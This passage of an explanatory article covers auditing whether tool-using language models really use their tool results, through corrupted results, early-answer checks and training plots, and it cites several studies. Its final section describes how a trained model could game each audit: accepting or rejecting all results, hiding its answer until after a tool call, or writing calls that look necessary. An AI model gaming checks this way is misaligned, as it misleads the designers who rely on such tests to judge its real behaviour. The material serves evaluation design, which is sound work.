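Replacing a tool's result can confuse the model, which can greatly lower its accuracy. When Wang, Peng and colleagues replaced every crop with an irrelevant one, Mini-o3's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 23.6%. But 84.8% of its attempts reached the limit on tool calls, often because the model noticed that the crops were wrong and kept asking for new ones. Forcing the model to answer at the limit recovered part of the lost accuracy. Changing only one result per attempt reduces this problem.

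A model can also rely on a result it doesn't need. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested models from the GPT family that answered 85% to 94% of a set of questions correctly without a code tool. When the tool returned false results, the models adopted those results on 49% to 60% of the questions they could answer alone. A student like this could change 170 answers in the audit without needing the calculator on any of those problems. To find out whether the student needed it, the designer would also have to run the problems without tools.

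### When a good student rejects a false result

A low count is harder to interpret, because a good student may read a false result and reject it. Here is what could happen after the calculator returns 1,746 for 48 × 37:

| What the student does | Answer |
|---|---|
| Uses 1,746 | 254 |
| Ignores the result and uses its own 1,776 | 224 |
| Notices the error and multiplies again by hand | 224 |
| Notices the error and repeats the call | 224 |

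The last three rows all count as unchanged answers, but only one is a student that ignores its tools.

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave models simple equations and a broken calculator's output. When asked to reason first, but not warned about errors, GPT-3.5 answered 46% correctly and GPT-4 86%. If a student in the audit resisted false results as well as GPT-4 did, only about 28 of its 200 answers would change, even if it had read every result. Newer models also miss some errors. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found that agents missed corrupted results in 41% of trials without an error message.

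The designer can make false results harder to spot by changing only one middle digit, as in 1,746. Sun and colleagues found that models rejected a number more often when more of its characters had changed, and that the size of the numerical difference mattered less. Most models also noticed a wrong last digit more easily than other wrong digits, and GPT-4 was good at spotting a flipped sign.

It also helps to record more than the answer. Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeV*, altered or removed the images that tools returned to three models, in four different ways. This table shows how often each model's behavior changed:

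| | Reasoning | Later tool calls | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 3–6% | under 1% | 5–6% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 17–40% | 3–18% | 1–4% |
| CodeV | 79–90% | 24–51% | 8–10% |

CodeV's reasoning nearly always changed, although judged only by its answers, it seems to rely on its tools almost as little as DeepEyes does. Hou and colleagues found that it often switched to reasoning without the image tool, or answered directly, and still reached the same answer.

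In the audit, the designer could read the 170 attempts whose answers didn't change. If the student questioned the false number or repeated the call in 120 of them, it reacted to the result in 150 of the 200 attempts, and the low count of changed answers mostly reflected good judgment. If it did so in only five, it probably didn't use the results of most of its calls. This second conclusion would be less certain, because some students may correct an error without mentioning it.

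*When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) uses similar categories, separating agents that accept a false result without checking it, those that accept it after checking, and those that recover. *When Tools Lie* (2026), which corrupts at most one result in each mathematics problem, also measures how often agents reject correct results. The audit's control runs can provide this figure too, which matters because a student that questions true results as often as false ones is not showing good judgment.

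### Two cheaper checks

Some warning signs can be detected without reruns. A program can search each trajectory for the final answer and flag any tool call made after the answer first appears. In the notebook problem, it would flag a student's call to `multiply` if the student had already written "224". It would also flag the teacher's calls in the t(g(16)) problem.

The search makes mistakes when the answer is a common number such as 1 or 2, or when the student could already give the answer but hasn't written it. A more reliable version cuts the attempt off before the call and makes the student answer. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang and colleagues similarly cut the reasoning at several points, sample answers at each, and measure how early the model can earn its reward.

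A tool call can be useful even when the model has already committed to its final answer. In Wang, Peng and colleagues' tests, models had committed before the call in about 58% of the attempts where the crop's content made no difference or the model was already nearly certain, but also in about 28% of the attempts where they used their tools well. Checking for early answers is therefore best for choosing which attempts to read or rerun.

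The other check is to plot the match rate during training alongside accuracy on problems the student has not practised. If both rise, the student may be learning what the designer hoped. If the match rate climbs from 60% to 90% while accuracy stays at 50%, the student is probably learning which tools to call without learning to solve more problems. But the same pattern could appear because the student has reached the limit of its ability, so finding the cause takes further investigation.

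The designer can also use the same data to compare accuracy in matching and non-matching attempts. A shrinking gap, like the one in the earlier Goodhart example, would be an early warning that a match was becoming a weaker predictor of a correct answer.

### What happens when a test becomes a reward

A designer with a good test will be tempted to train on it. The results of Proof-of-Use and TACO suggest that this can work, but for each test, a model can get a high score more easily than by doing what the test was meant to measure.

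If the audit were used to reward the student for changing its answer when the calculator's result changes, the student could earn the reward by accepting whatever the calculator returned, and training would discourage it from catching errors. If the reward were for rejecting false results instead, the student could earn it by rejecting the calculator's results in general, including correct ones.

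The search for early answers is even easier to defeat, because the student can keep the answer out of its written reasoning until after the call. That would make the reasoning less informative, as other rewards for written reasoning do. The necessity penalty in *Spurious Tool Use* avoids this problem because its judge receives only the question and the call, but the student could learn to write calls that look necessary when they aren't.

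The plot of match rate against accuracy doesn't score individual attempts, so it is hard to use as a reward. It can still become less informative if the designer tries dozens of settings and keeps the one with the best-looking plot.

A test is worth using in training when decorative calls are common and faking the test is harder for the student than using the tool properly. The designer should then keep a different test for auditing. For instance, if the training test replaces the tool's result with unrelated text, the audit could change a single fact in a relevant passage. Tests that reward the student for being gullible or hiding an answer are better kept out of training.

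Keeping the audit separate adds little work. Choi and colleagues scored about 25,000 attempts to train each student, while the audit above needs only 400 partial reruns. Hou and colleagues show the advantage of this separation. They rewarded CodeV for crops that contained relevant evidence and never trained it to react to altered images, so its strong reaction to them is better evidence of real tool use than the same reaction from a model trained on the test.
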